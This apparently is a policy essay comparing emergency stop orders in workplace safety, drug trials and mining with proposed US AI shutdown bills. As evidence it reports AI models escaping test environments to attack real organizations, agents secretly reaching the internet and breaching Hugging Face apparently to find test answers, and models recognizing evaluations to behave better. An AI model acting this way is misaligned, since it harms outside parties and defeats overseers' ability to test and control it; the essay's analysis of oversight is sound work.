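Nathan Calvin of Encode objected more broadly that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy had dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A company can reasonably want flexibility, so the rule would work like a trial's stopping rule only if an outside body held it.

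A usable rule for AI might be to pause training if a model tries to get around its restrictions in more than two of 100 test runs, until an outside reviewer has examined why. At least one test result would have triggered such a rule. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 with the safeguards used for released models switched off. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organizations.

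### When the earlier tests miss the danger

A stopping rule works only if there is time to see the result of one step before taking the next. In March 2006, researchers in London gave six healthy men TGN1412, an experimental antibody that acts on the immune system. Britain's medicines regulator had authorized the trial, and the dose was about 500 times smaller than one that monkeys had tolerated. Within hours all six men were dangerously ill, with several organs failing, but they survived after intensive care.

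The evidence before the trial was of the usual kind, and it wrongly suggested that the drug was safe. Later research suggested that the relevant immune cells in the monkeys lacked the molecule that the drug attached to in humans, so the monkeys could not have shown the reaction. An official applying the p × r × L rule on the morning of the trial would have used a very low p and let the trial go ahead.

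Staggering the doses would have been a much easier precaution. Waiting a day between volunteers would have delayed the trial only slightly, so it would have been worth doing even if the chance of harm had seemed tiny. It probably wouldn't have protected the first man, but it could have kept the other five out of intensive care.

In AI, a smaller or earlier model is the equivalent of the monkeys. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, in which case good behaviour in the last model would be weak evidence about the next one. The equivalent of waiting a day is to pause at a checkpoint and test the model before continuing the run or giving the model wider access.

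### How far to trust the evidence about AI

Checkpoint tests help only if they are informative, and there are reasons to doubt that they are. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is one of the most detailed attempts by any developer to show that its models are safe enough. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, the report runs to 186 pages and raises the company's rating of the risk from misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low".

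Three METR researchers reviewed that part of the report and agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). But they attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

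If the review is right, its reassurance won't last long. Developers are trying to make their models more capable, so the main reason for thinking the risk is low will get weaker with each new model. An official relying on the review would have no ground to stop the models it covered. A missing-information ground might well apply to the next generation, because the developer's methods might not detect an increase in danger.

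The researchers called the review relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and the researchers didn't change their conclusions. A trial's monitoring board would normally see the underlying data, and the sponsor couldn't veto its advice.

#### Models that recognize tests

Unlike a drug in a trial, a model may be able to tell a test from real use and behave better in the test. METR (2026) named this as its main disagreement in an earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, because it could weaken the results of the company's alignment tests. Anthropic's August report also lists it as a limitation.

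Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models can recognize the test. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models without ever failing a safe one. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. Now suppose that dangerous models recognize the test half the time and behave well whenever they do. The test catches only 45% of them, and a model that passes has nearly a 6% chance of being dangerous. In the case of the 100,000 chips, if a dangerous model would certainly cause the possible $10 billion loss, the 6% chance would justify stopping the run, but the 1% chance would not.

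A bad test result is therefore more informative than a good one, so it should be easier to order a stop because a model failed a test than to lift one because it passed.

Experts disagree about how common the problem is. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up work on the AISI incident, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training might have improved their behavior, or they might have detected the evaluation. An official deciding whether to lift a stop would need to know which explanation is right.

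Even when a model does something harmful, the cause can be unclear. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the mistake explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later backed away from the letter, according to Calvin's list of complaints. The harm to a company is the same whether a model attacks it believing it is imaginary or attacks it without caring whether it is real, but these are different problems.

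Developers may also overlook evidence that they already have. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 records and found three of the four incidents. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering records for METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. That result is fairly reassuring, but for seven months nobody could have based a stop order on the fourth incident because it was unknown.

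### The Hugging Face breach under each bill

The July 2026 breach is the best available test of the AI bills' triggers, because OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) records what the company knew and when. The trouble started in May and June, when OpenAI was training several research models that it never meant to release. Copies of the models, running as agents, found ways to communicate with each other and reach the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May.

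In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. Responders fixed the weaknesses they knew about but hadn't grasped what the agents had been doing, and OpenAI restarted its tests of the models' hacking ability. Within days agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find answers to the test. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. It then quarantined the main model involved and delayed some of its training runs.

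Under the **FRONTIER Act**, the type of danger would have qualified, since the models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and escaped their developer's control. But although the bill counts intangible property, the limited private data the agents obtained falls far short of $1 billion in damage, so the Secretary would have had to argue that models capable of this could soon do something far worse. That might have been enough for a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. But OpenAI itself didn't work out what was happening until 20 July, and it locked the main model away soon afterwards, so there was hardly any time when the Secretary could have both known about the risk and called it imminent.

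Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the dispute would have been about the exclusion for "red-teaming or other structured testing", since the breach began in an internal test, as OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement. The bill helps the government by defining red-teaming, in which testers deliberately provoke a model, as taking place in a controlled environment, but it helps the company by leaving "other structured testing" undefined.

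The events in May might have been easier to act on. They happened during training, which isn't obviously testing, and the bill's definition of losing control includes a model that alters safety restrictions without permission. A company would have to report such an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. If the team's observations in late May had counted, a report would have been due by mid-June, about a month before the breach. OpenAI could argue that the agents got around the restrictions without altering them, or that a company isn't "aware" of something its leaders don't understand.

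**Anthropic's draft** would have been harder to use than the FRONTIER Act, because the government would have had to prove to a judge that there was a danger of similar size. Calvin's complaint that the draft sets an "enormously high bar" for blocking a model seems right in this case. The **MONITOR Act** wouldn't have applied to the main model, since OpenAI had no plans to release it.

The emergency power in the SAFE AI Act looks better suited to a breach in progress. A break-in at another company's systems is plausibly a "serious and immediate danger", and the phrase doesn't require 50 casualties. Government evaluators inside OpenAI might also have heard about the activity in May. But they might have missed its significance, as the company's own staff did, and the signs that mattered are much easier to see in hindsight.

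Missing information would probably have been the most useful ground for a stop order, but none of the bills' emergency powers includes it. When OpenAI wanted to restart its tests in July, it couldn't have fully explained how its agents had been reaching the internet. A rule requiring that explanation would have kept the tests on hold until the company had combined what its teams knew. It would also have caused little disruption, because only the hacking tests would have had to wait.

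## Hearings and appeals

*Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that when the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, three days after their launch, Anthropic replied that the way around Fable 5's safeguards was narrow and that people could reproduce it on other models already in use. No independent body was responsible for settling this factual dispute quickly. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the general statute under which firms challenge federal agencies in court. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommended rules on how much notice a developer gets before an order takes effect and how the developer can appeal the order or have it narrowed.

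### Stopping first and hearing the firm later

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking property "without due process of law". This usually means the government must give notice and a hearing before it acts, but the Supreme Court has long allowed exceptions.

The modern test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge lost his Social Security disability benefits without an oral hearing beforehand, and he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one. The Court weighed three things:

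1. how much the person stands to lose;
2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help; and
3. the government's interest, including what the extra safeguard would cost.

Eldridge lost because the agency had told him its reasons and let him answer in writing, the decision depended mostly on medical reports, and he could have a full hearing later and receive the missed payments if he won. An AI developer is worse off on the last point, because it can't recover the months in which a competitor overtook it.

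An example with numbers shows how the test works, though the Court doesn't put numbers on these factors itself. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips, a wrongful 45-day halt wastes $324 million. Suppose that a week of hearings before the order would cut the chance of a wrongful halt from 30% to 20%. The hearings would save $32 million on average. Suppose also that the possible loss is $10 billion and the order would prevent all of it. Hearing the developer first is then worthwhile only if the chance of the harm happening during that week is below about 0.3%. Whether to hold hearings first therefore depends mostly on how soon the harm could happen.

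Long before *Mathews*, the Court had let officials act first in emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors wanted to destroy 47 barrels of poultry they thought had gone bad. The warehouse company argued that there was time for a hearing because the poultry was in cold storage. The Court let the city act first because the owner could sue afterwards. The inspectors would then have to prove to a jury that the food was unfit, and their earlier opinion wouldn't settle the matter.

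The city had also blocked the warehouse's other business until the company handed over the poultry. The Court thought this looked arbitrary and indefensible, although the company didn't press the point. An AI regulator who shut down a whole company to get at one model might face the same criticism.

*Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950) went further, because it did not require physical danger. The FDA had ordered a series of seizures of Nutrilite, a food supplement, because it thought the booklet sold with the product was misleading. The company wanted a hearing before the agency decided that it had probable cause to seize. The Court refused to require one, even though the seizures could badly damage the business in the meantime. The company would still get a full trial in court on whether the labelling broke the law.

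*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is the closest precedent for the AI bills. It concerned a 1977 law on strip mining, separate from the Mine Act and run by the Interior Department. Federal inspectors had to halt any mining that broke the law and either endangered the public or was about to cause significant environmental harm. Mining companies complained that the criteria were vague and the hearing came too late. The Court upheld the power. The statute defined the danger specifically enough, and it gave companies several protections:

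- A company could ask for temporary relief, and the Secretary of the Interior had to answer within five days.
- The order lapsed after 30 days unless the government held a public hearing at or near the mine.
- A company that was still unhappy could go to court.

The Court accepted that inspectors would sometimes get it wrong, but didn't think this made the whole system unconstitutional.

An emergency power over AI would therefore probably survive a due process challenge if a real hearing followed soon enough. How soon is less clear. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court accepted a process that could take 90 days to decide whether a suspended bank president could return to work. But a grand jury had already indicted him, so somebody outside the agency had looked at the evidence. A developer under an emergency order might not have had any outside review.

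### A tribunal that decides the facts afresh

When a British firm appeals, an employment tribunal forms its own view of the facts, with due regard for the inspector's expertise, and can cancel, confirm or change the notice. The hard question has been what the tribunal should do when the inspector acted sensibly but turned out to be wrong.

The High Court of Justice's *Rotary Yorkshire Ltd v Hague* (2014) describes how inspectors visiting a building site in Leeds in December 2012 found exposed electrical conductors in a high-voltage room. The positions of the switches and locks suggested the power was off, and the inspectors believed it was. But the company had no records to prove it, and nobody qualified to test the equipment was there that day. The inspectors banned access to the room except to make it safe. The next day a qualified person confirmed that the conductors had been dead all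 along.

The tribunal upheld the notice but changed the reason for it. The inspectors had written that somebody could make the conductors live, but the tribunal thought the chance of that was negligible. The new reason was that the conductors were exposed and nobody could prove they were dead. In effect, the tribunal approved a stop because information was missing.

The Court of Appeal sided with the inspector in 2015. It held that a tribunal should consider only what the inspector knew or ought to have known, because otherwise the tribunal might criticize a notice that the inspector had been right to issue.

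Three years later the UK Supreme Court rejected this approach in *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018). In April 2013 inspectors visiting a Chevron installation in the North Sea had found corrosion on the stairs and gratings leading to the helicopter deck. One of them tested a panel by striking it with a fire axe. They concluded that people could fall through, and served a prohibition notice. Chevron later removed the metalwork and had it tested. Everything passed the British strength standard except the panel the inspector had hit, and the damage made it impossible to tell whether that panel had been safe.

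The tribunal said it would have confirmed a modified version of the notice on the evidence available in April 2013, but it cancelled the notice because of the later tests. The Supreme Court agreed with the tribunal. An inspector's opinion is enough to issue a notice, but an appeal decides whether the risk existed when the notice was issued. Any relevant evidence is admissible, even if it appeared later.

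One practical reason for the ruling was that an inspector cannot withdraw an immediate notice. Even if the firm's new evidence convinces the inspector, only an appeal can remove the notice. Under the Court of Appeal's approach, a firm could have been stuck with a notice that everyone agreed was unnecessary.

The inspector argued that the risk of being proved wrong would make officials hesitate. The Supreme Court thought inspectors might feel freer to act if they knew a tribunal could correct a mistake, and it said that a cancelled notice is no criticism of the inspector. The court's reasoning seems right for a staircase but is less convincing for a training run. A correction that comes years later is of very little use to the developer, and Chevron waited almost five years for the final judgment.

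*Chevron* also creates a problem for any AI law that lets officials stop a model because too little is known about it. If the legal question is whether the model was dangerous, later tests showing that it was harmless would defeat the order, as they did for Chevron's stairs. Those tests would be irrelevant if the question is whether the developer had the required information when the order was issued. Congress would therefore need to say which question the reviewer has to answer.

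### An eighteen-month appeal over a one-day stop

The Employment Tribunals' *Clancy Docwra Limited v Mark Welsh* shows the *Chevron* approach in an ordinary case. On 22 June 2022 an inspector passing a site in Lincolnshire saw two men in a trench connecting a water pipe. The soil looked crumbly to him, and he thought the sides should have been sloped or stepped. He told the men to get out and served a notice on their employer. They agreed to step the sides, and work resumed the next day.

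The company appealed anyway, within the 21 days allowed. Three tribunal members heard the case over four days in May 2023. The trench turned out to be at most a metre deep, but five metres long and 2.7 metres wide, which gave the men plenty of room to escape. The regulator's own expert thought a collapse unlikely. He said a collapse would cause serious injury only if a worker had his head between the pipe and the side of the trench at the time, and he accepted that nobody needed to work like that.

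The tribunal also noticed that the inspector had let one of the men stand at the edge to measure the depth, which he presumably wouldn't have done if he had expected the edge to give way. In December 2023 the tribunal cancelled the notice, finding no "real, material risk".

The stop lasted about a day, but the appeal took almost 18 months. Firms appeal anyway to protect their reputation. The regulator told the Supreme Court in *Chevron* that firms very commonly appeal to keep a notice off the public register, where a customer comparing bids might see it. A successful appeal keeps the notice off the register.

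A prohibition notice stays in force during an appeal unless the tribunal suspends it, whereas an appeal automatically suspends an improvement notice. Breaking a prohibition notice is a crime even if the tribunal later cancels the notice, so a firm that expects to win its appeal must still comply.

The firm may also have to choose between presenting its full case on appeal and protecting its defence in a later prosecution. While the property company Shiva had two appeals pending, the regulator announced that it intended to prosecute the firm. Shiva asked the tribunal to pause the appeals because its evidence might help the prosecutors. The tribunal refused, and DWF's *Appeals against Prohibition Notices* (2021) reports that the appeal court agreed, because the public interest clearly favoured deciding the appeals first. A developer at an emergency hearing on a dangerous model would face the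 same choice if criminal charges were possible.

We can't tell from these cases how often firms win, because disputes that reach the higher courts are unusual. Even a reliable success rate would be hard to interpret. Most firms can fix a scaffold or a trench faster than they can prepare an appeal, so those that do appeal probably tend to have strong evidence or a lot to lose. A low number of appeals could mean that inspectors are usually right, or just that appealing isn't worth the trouble. AI developers would probably appeal far more often, since a stop could cost them hundreds of millions of dollars.

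### Review of mine orders

An American mine operator has 30 days to ask the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent body like the British tribunal, to cancel an imminent danger order. But the Mine Act forbids the Commission and the courts to suspend the order while they consider the case, so the only quick way to reopen the area is to remove the danger.

The Commission also defers more to inspectors than a British tribunal does. Its judges generally ask whether the inspector reasonably examined the facts available at the time and reached a reasonable conclusion. This resembles the approach in *Rotary Yorkshire*, which the UK Supreme Court rejected.

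The Act also gives miners' representatives the right to challenge orders, including a decision to lift one. Most appeal systems let only the firm object, so reviewers hear about stops that were too strict and rarely about stops that ended too soon. An AI law could give a similar right to a developer's own safety staff, who might be the only people not involved in the decision who know enough to use it.

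### Arguing with the FDA

A drug sponsor that disagrees with a clinical hold usually has to persuade the FDA to lift it. The sponsor can ask the division that ordered the hold to reconsider, and then appeal to more senior officials.

Companies asked for something better when the FDA wrote the rules in 1987. One commenter pointed out that the FDA's promise to try to discuss a problem before ordering a hold could mean anything from a casual phone call to a formal meeting. The FDA replied that it would try in good faith, but that the form of the discussion would depend on how urgent the danger was and who was available.

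The agency had already tried a formal appeals process. Sponsors could use it to contest requests for extra studies or for changes to a trial. Companies complained that it was too complicated for small disputes and too rigid for big scientific ones. The FDA largely agreed, noting that in more than a year hardly anyone had used it successfully, and replaced it with three informal measures:

- An ombudsman deals with administrative problems, such as late replies and meetings that nobody will schedule.
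- A sponsor with a scientific complaint talks to the reviewers first and can then request a meeting with their supervisors.
- The sponsor can bring its own experts to that meeting and suggest that the FDA invite outside advisers.

Companies wanted a right to take scientific disputes to one of the FDA's standing committees of outside experts. The agency refused because there were too many possible disputes and the committees met too rarely. It would decide for itself whether to consult them. Its reasons for refusing would be weaker in AI, where a regulator would supervise only a few developers and might issue very few orders.

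Sponsors can sue, but they rarely do, and judges tend to defer to the FDA on science. Vanda, an American drug company, wanted to give patients its stomach drug tradipitant for longer than 12 weeks. The FDA imposed a partial hold because the company hadn't done a nine-month safety study in animals other than rodents, which usually means dogs. Vanda argued that the study was unnecessary. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington upheld the hold, without deciding whether the study was worth doing.

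Suing also risks antagonizing a regulator whose approval the company will need later, which probably matters more than the legal standard. An AI developer that depends on the government for contracts or informal permission to release models may be just as reluctant to sue.

### The FRONTIER Act's timetable

The FRONTIER Act, at least in the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, sets a much tighter schedule than any of these systems. It allows 10 days to request a hearing on a provisional order and gives the Secretary of Commerce up to 30 more days to decide. The order expires after 45 days.

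The order can also lapse sooner, seven days after the decision. A developer that applies the day after the order arrives must get a decision by day 31, so the order lapses by day 38. A developer with its evidence ready could therefore shorten the order by a week.

At the hearing, the Secretary must support the order with "adequate evidence," a term the bill doesn't define. In the rules for federal contractors, the same phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is well below the standard for winning an ordinary civil case. The Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary chooses, also decides whether the evidence is adequate, so the hearing is more like arguing with the FDA than appealing to a British tribunal.

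The bill has a strange gap here as well. The Secretary can issue a final order once the hearing has been decided, but the text doesn't say that the decision must have gone against the developer. A Secretary who lost the hearing and issued a final order anyway would have a weak case in court, but the developer would have to go to court to challenge the order.

No court may review or suspend a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse on day 45 without issuing a final one, no court will ever review it in the ordinary way. An official could therefore stop a model for six weeks on weak evidence without having to defend the decision to a judge.

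The exception is for claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. It may not cover a claim by a developer who accepts that the power is valid but says the Secretary used it for a forbidden reason. Courts are reluctant to read a statute as completely barring constitutional claims, so a judge might stretch the exception to cover that claim.

The worry is plausible. A federal judge in California ruled that the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in retaliation for the company's public criticism, not because of a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.

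After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. If the Secretary issued the final order on day 44 and the developer sued the next day, the court might not set a schedule until day 55. Fifty-five days is nearly half the time a training run at the bill's threshold would take on ten thousand chips.

The court can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Judges ask whether the official considered the evidence and explained the decision sensibly, and they normally look only at the evidence the official had. New tests helped Chevron, but tests showing that the model was harmless would probably not help the developer in court. The developer would have to take them back to the Secretary with a request to lift the order.

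The bill applies the same demanding standard to temporary relief. Normally a judge can suspend a government decision if the challenger will probably win and would suffer serious harm in the meantime. Under the bill, the judge would first have to find the final order unlawful, which takes longer.

The older law closest in design to the FRONTIER Act is the strip-mining law in *Hodel*. Both provide for an immediate order with an automatic expiry date, a fast hearing inside the department, and then review in the courts. But the mining law required the Secretary of the Interior to answer a request for temporary relief within five days, while the FRONTIER Act allows 30 days for the hearing.

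### Forty-eight hours, or a judge first

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider a shutdown order, and the Secretary would have five days to reply. The order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't reply, that would count as a refusal.

Forty-eight hours is very little time to work out why a model misbehaved, so in most of these petitions the company could probably say little more than that it disagrees. But the company can go to the federal appeals court in Washington at any time in the first 60 days, and the bill doesn't make it wait for the Secretary's answer, so it could reach a judge weeks earlier than under the FRONTIER Act. The bill also doesn't stop that court from suspending the order under the court's ordinary rules.

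The first stage resembles a clinical hold because the company has to persuade the agency that stopped it, and the stop continues if the agency does not respond. Under the FRONTIER Act, the order would expire instead.

Anthropic's draft, like the OSH Act, requires a judge's decision before a halt. According to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026), a single federal court in Washington could suspend a model for an initial 45 days. The court would have to consider the harm the order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Hashim reports Calvin's objection that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model running. A judge would presumably consider that harm anyway, but the developer's lawyers would point out that Congress had listed only the harm from the order.

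Anthropic had itself suggested a compromise a few months earlier, in its June policy framework (Anthropic, 2026). It listed court enforcement as one option for preventing overreach, and added that, for imminent catastrophic risks, the law could allow provisional measures that would end after a set period unless a court upheld them. That would let an official stop a model at once while guaranteeing a judge's decision soon afterwards, which none of the three bills does.

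| Order | Who hears the first challenge | Time to ask | Time to decide | Can the order be suspended meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British prohibition notice | Employment tribunal | 21 days | No fixed limit | Yes, by the tribunal |
| Clinical hold | The FDA | No fixed limit | 30 days after a complete response | Only the FDA normally lifts it |
| US mine order for imminent danger | Independent commission | 30 days | No fixed limit | No |
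| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Secretary of Commerce | 10 days | 30 days | Not by a court, apart from some constitutional claims |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | 48 hours | 5 days | Probably, by the appeals court |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, before any stop | Not applicable | Not known | Not applicable |

### Can a stop ruin a firm before anyone hears it?

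The obvious objection to issuing an order before holding a hearing is that the hearing can't help a firm that has already gone out of business. A large developer would probably survive 45 days of idle chips, but a smaller one that had borrowed heavily to pay for a single run might not. Its lenders and customers could leave as soon as they heard about the order, whatever the hearing later decided. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones, which helps a little, though news of a halted run would probably leak anyway.

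Government action can do this kind of damage even when nothing has to shut down. In March 2026 Anthropic sued and asked the court to block a ban on government use of its technology, arguing that the ban could cost it billions in revenue. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reported that Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. She delayed the order for seven days so that the government could appeal.

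This case weakens the argument that judges are too slow to be involved early. A judge dealt with a complicated national security dispute in under four weeks, while the FRONTIER Act would keep judges out for up to six and a half weeks.

Some dangers can't wait for a hearing. If a developer is about to publish a model's weights, advance notice gives it a reason to publish sooner, and no later order can recall the copies. A model that is breaking into other companies' computers can do a lot of damage in a week. Likewise, the inspectors in Leeds shouldn't have to leave the high-voltage room open until a tribunal can meet.

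But this is an argument against waiting for a judge before stopping the model, and it doesn't explain why a judge should have to wait 45 days afterwards. A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally lasts no more than 14 days, and the judge can extend it only once, for a similar period, without the other side's consent. If an emergency AI order likewise lapsed after 14 days unless a judge found that it had reasonable support, a mistake in the 100,000-chip example would cost about $101 million in idle chips instead of $324 million. The order would still take effect at once, so it would give the same protection against an immediate danger.

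Two weeks may be too short for a judge to understand the evidence about a frontier model, but the judge would only need to decide whether the official had a reasonable basis for worrying, not whether the model was safe. Technical assessors could help the judge. The British statute already lets tribunals appoint assessors for appeals against safety notices, and Congress could let the Washington court do the same.

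A narrower order, such as one that cuts off a model's internet access but lets training continue, also harms the developer much less if the official is wrong, so there is less need under the *Mathews* test for a hearing beforehand.

### Secret evidence

A firm can't answer evidence it hasn't seen. In AI, the evidence might come from an intelligence agency, a competitor or a whistleblower, and each could have reasons to keep it secret.

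Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must give the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied" at the hearing. The bill lets the Secretary redact published orders and send Congress a classified annex, but it has no such exception for the hearing. Under a literal reading, the Secretary would have to share classified evidence with the developer or build the case without it. The government would almost certainly ask Congress to change this, or argue that other laws on classified information still apply.

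The AI Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, so some of the evidence seems quite likely to be secret. Yet the bill doesn't give a company that asks for reconsideration access to any evidence.

The courts might fill that gap. *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) concerned a Chinese-owned company that the President had ordered to give up wind farms near a US Navy site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the company was entitled to see and respond to the unclassified evidence, but not to see the classified evidence. The same court would hear challenges under the AI Kill Switch Act and appeals under the FRONTIER Act.

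This compromise works badly if the whole case is classified. Britain sometimes uses special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue against the government, but mostly can't discuss it with the person they represent. That restriction would be a serious flaw in AI cases, because the developer's own engineers might be the only people who could say whether a test result was misleading. Giving a few of those engineers clearance in advance would be better.

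In many cases secrecy would also defeat the purpose of the order. If somebody has found a way around a model's safeguards, it makes sense to keep the method from the public, but the developer needs to know exactly how it works to fix the safeguards. Withholding it from the developer would mostly prolong the danger.

### Paying for a mistaken stop

In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago destroy the poultry partly because the owner could sue for its value if the inspectors were wrong. Modern laws usually give the recipient of a stop order a chance to have it cancelled, but no money for the time lost.

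British courts have been unsympathetic to firms that seek damages over stop orders. In *Harris v Evans* (1998), an inspector advised local councils that a mobile crane used for bungee jumps needed a certificate. The councils served notices on the man who ran the jumps, and he lost business. He claimed the advice was negligent, but the Court of Appeal wouldn't let him sue, because he could have used the statutory appeal and because the threat of damages might make inspectors too cautious.

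American law is also strict. In March 1989, after anonymous callers had threatened to poison fruit, the FDA found traces of cyanide in two grapes from Chile and stopped Chilean fruit from entering the country. Growers and importers sued over their losses, arguing that the agency's laboratory had blundered. The courts dismissed the claims because Congress has not agreed to let people sue the government over policy judgments of this kind.

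The Mine Act even requires the operator to pay miners sent home by an order for the rest of their shift and, if the order is still in force, for up to four hours of the next one. Congress evidently worried more about miners hiding a danger to protect their wages than about operators having to stop work unnecessarily. An AI developer's engineers are much better paid, but many own shares in the company, which gives them a similar reason to keep quiet.

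Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act would compensate a developer for a mistaken order. Compensating developers whenever a model turned out to be harmless would be expensive, because officials who weigh harm against cost will often, and rightly, stop harmless models. With a possible loss of $10 billion, the 45-day halt was worthwhile if the chance of harm exceeded about 4%. If officials issued 20 such orders at a 5% chance each, about 19 would prevent nothing, and paying for the idle chips in those cases would cost roughly $6.2 billion. The orders would still be worth issuing, since together they would prevent about $8 billion of harm on average, but few officials would want to defend the 19 payments before Congress.

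A more sensible rule would be to pay the developer only when the official had no reasonable basis for the order. The reviewer would then decide separately whether the danger was real, which determines if the stop continues, and whether the official acted reasonably, which determines if the developer gets any money. The tribunal in *Chevron* found no real danger, but it would have kept a version of the notice on the evidence available to the inspector. Under this rule, Chevron could have used its stairs again but would have received nothing for the time they were closed.

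## Whether firms obey, and what stops achieve

An appeal is the lawful way to resist a stop order. A firm can also ignore the order, or obey it for a week and then go back to its old habits. No regulator in this comparison appears to publish the share of its stop orders that firms obey, so most of the evidence is indirect. It is also easy to misread, because people use "compliance" for three different things:

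1. The firm ceases the activity.
2. The firm fixes the hazard.
3. The firm stays safe after work resumes.

A mine with an unguarded conveyor roller ceases the unsafe work by switching off the belt, and fixes the hazard by fitting a guard. It stays safe by keeping the guard on months later, when the crew is behind schedule and no inspector is around. A firm can also cease without fixing anything, as a drug company does when it abandons a trial.

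### Prosecutions for ignoring British notices

The most detailed figures on prosecutions for ignoring prohibition notices come from the first years of the system. Hansard's *Prohibition and improvement notices*, a ministerial answer in Parliament, reports that British authorities served 11,534 prohibition notices from 1975 to 1978. Prosecutors brought 31 charges of ignoring one and won 30 of them.

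That is about one charge for every 370 notices, but firms may have ignored a much larger share. The count leaves out cases brought by local authorities, and nobody knows how many breaches inspectors missed or chose not to take to court. The figures are consistent with firms ignoring about 1% of the notices, if inspectors caught half of all breaches and prosecuted half of those, or about 13%, if they caught a fifth and prosecuted a tenth of those.

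Relative to the number served, charges were nearly four times as common for improvement notices as for prohibition notices. Firms may have taken prohibition notices more seriously, or inspectors may have found it easier to prove that a firm had missed a deadline than that it had secretly restarted a machine.

Factory inspectors served 281 prohibition notices under the asbestos regulations from 1975 to 1978, and the minister Patrick Mayhew told Parliament that firms had complied with all of them, according to Hansard. He didn't explain how the inspectors had checked, or say whether the firms handled asbestos safely afterwards.

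Newer totals combine prosecutions for ignoring a notice with those over accidents and other offences. HSE completed 246 prosecutions in 2024/25, about one for every 18 notices of both kinds it served that year, so prosecutions for ignoring a notice must be much rarer than that. Gordons LLP's *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026) puts the latest annual total at 250 prosecutions and £34.5 million in fines.

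The courts can take years to punish a firm that ignores a stop order. In September 2022, inspectors visited a building site on White Lion Street in London and served notices over work at height and poor site management, then served more over the next 12 months as they found further breaches. The contractor, VNP Constructions, pleaded guilty to two counts of ignoring a prohibition notice and one other offence. In January 2026 the court fined the company £7,200 and its director £10,800, according to HSE's *Director and company fined after failing to comply with enforcement notices*. A firm could easily lose more than £7,200 by halting a building project.

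Other sentences have been much heavier. One construction firm paid £165,000 after ignoring a prohibition notice at an apartment building, HSE's *News updates* (2025) reported. Tahir Karim, a director of a Welsh car salvage company, went to prison for failing to comply with notices, according to BLM's *Director Sentenced To 12 Months In Prison* (2022).

People who need little equipment may be the hardest to stop. A prohibition notice barred Mehmet Kalyoncu, a gas fitter, from doing any more gas work until he had registered with the official scheme. He kept working, and HSE found out only when someone referred a later job to it. He received a suspended prison sentence.

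### Mine orders and clinical holds

An American mine operator that knowingly disobeys a withdrawal order can face a fine of up to $250,000 and a year in prison. After an earlier conviction, the maximums rise to $500,000 and five years. The published totals count the orders issued, not how often operators break them. Since an inspector normally has to be satisfied before the area reopens, the end of an order is fairly good evidence that the operator fixed the hazard, but weaker evidence that nobody went back in before then.

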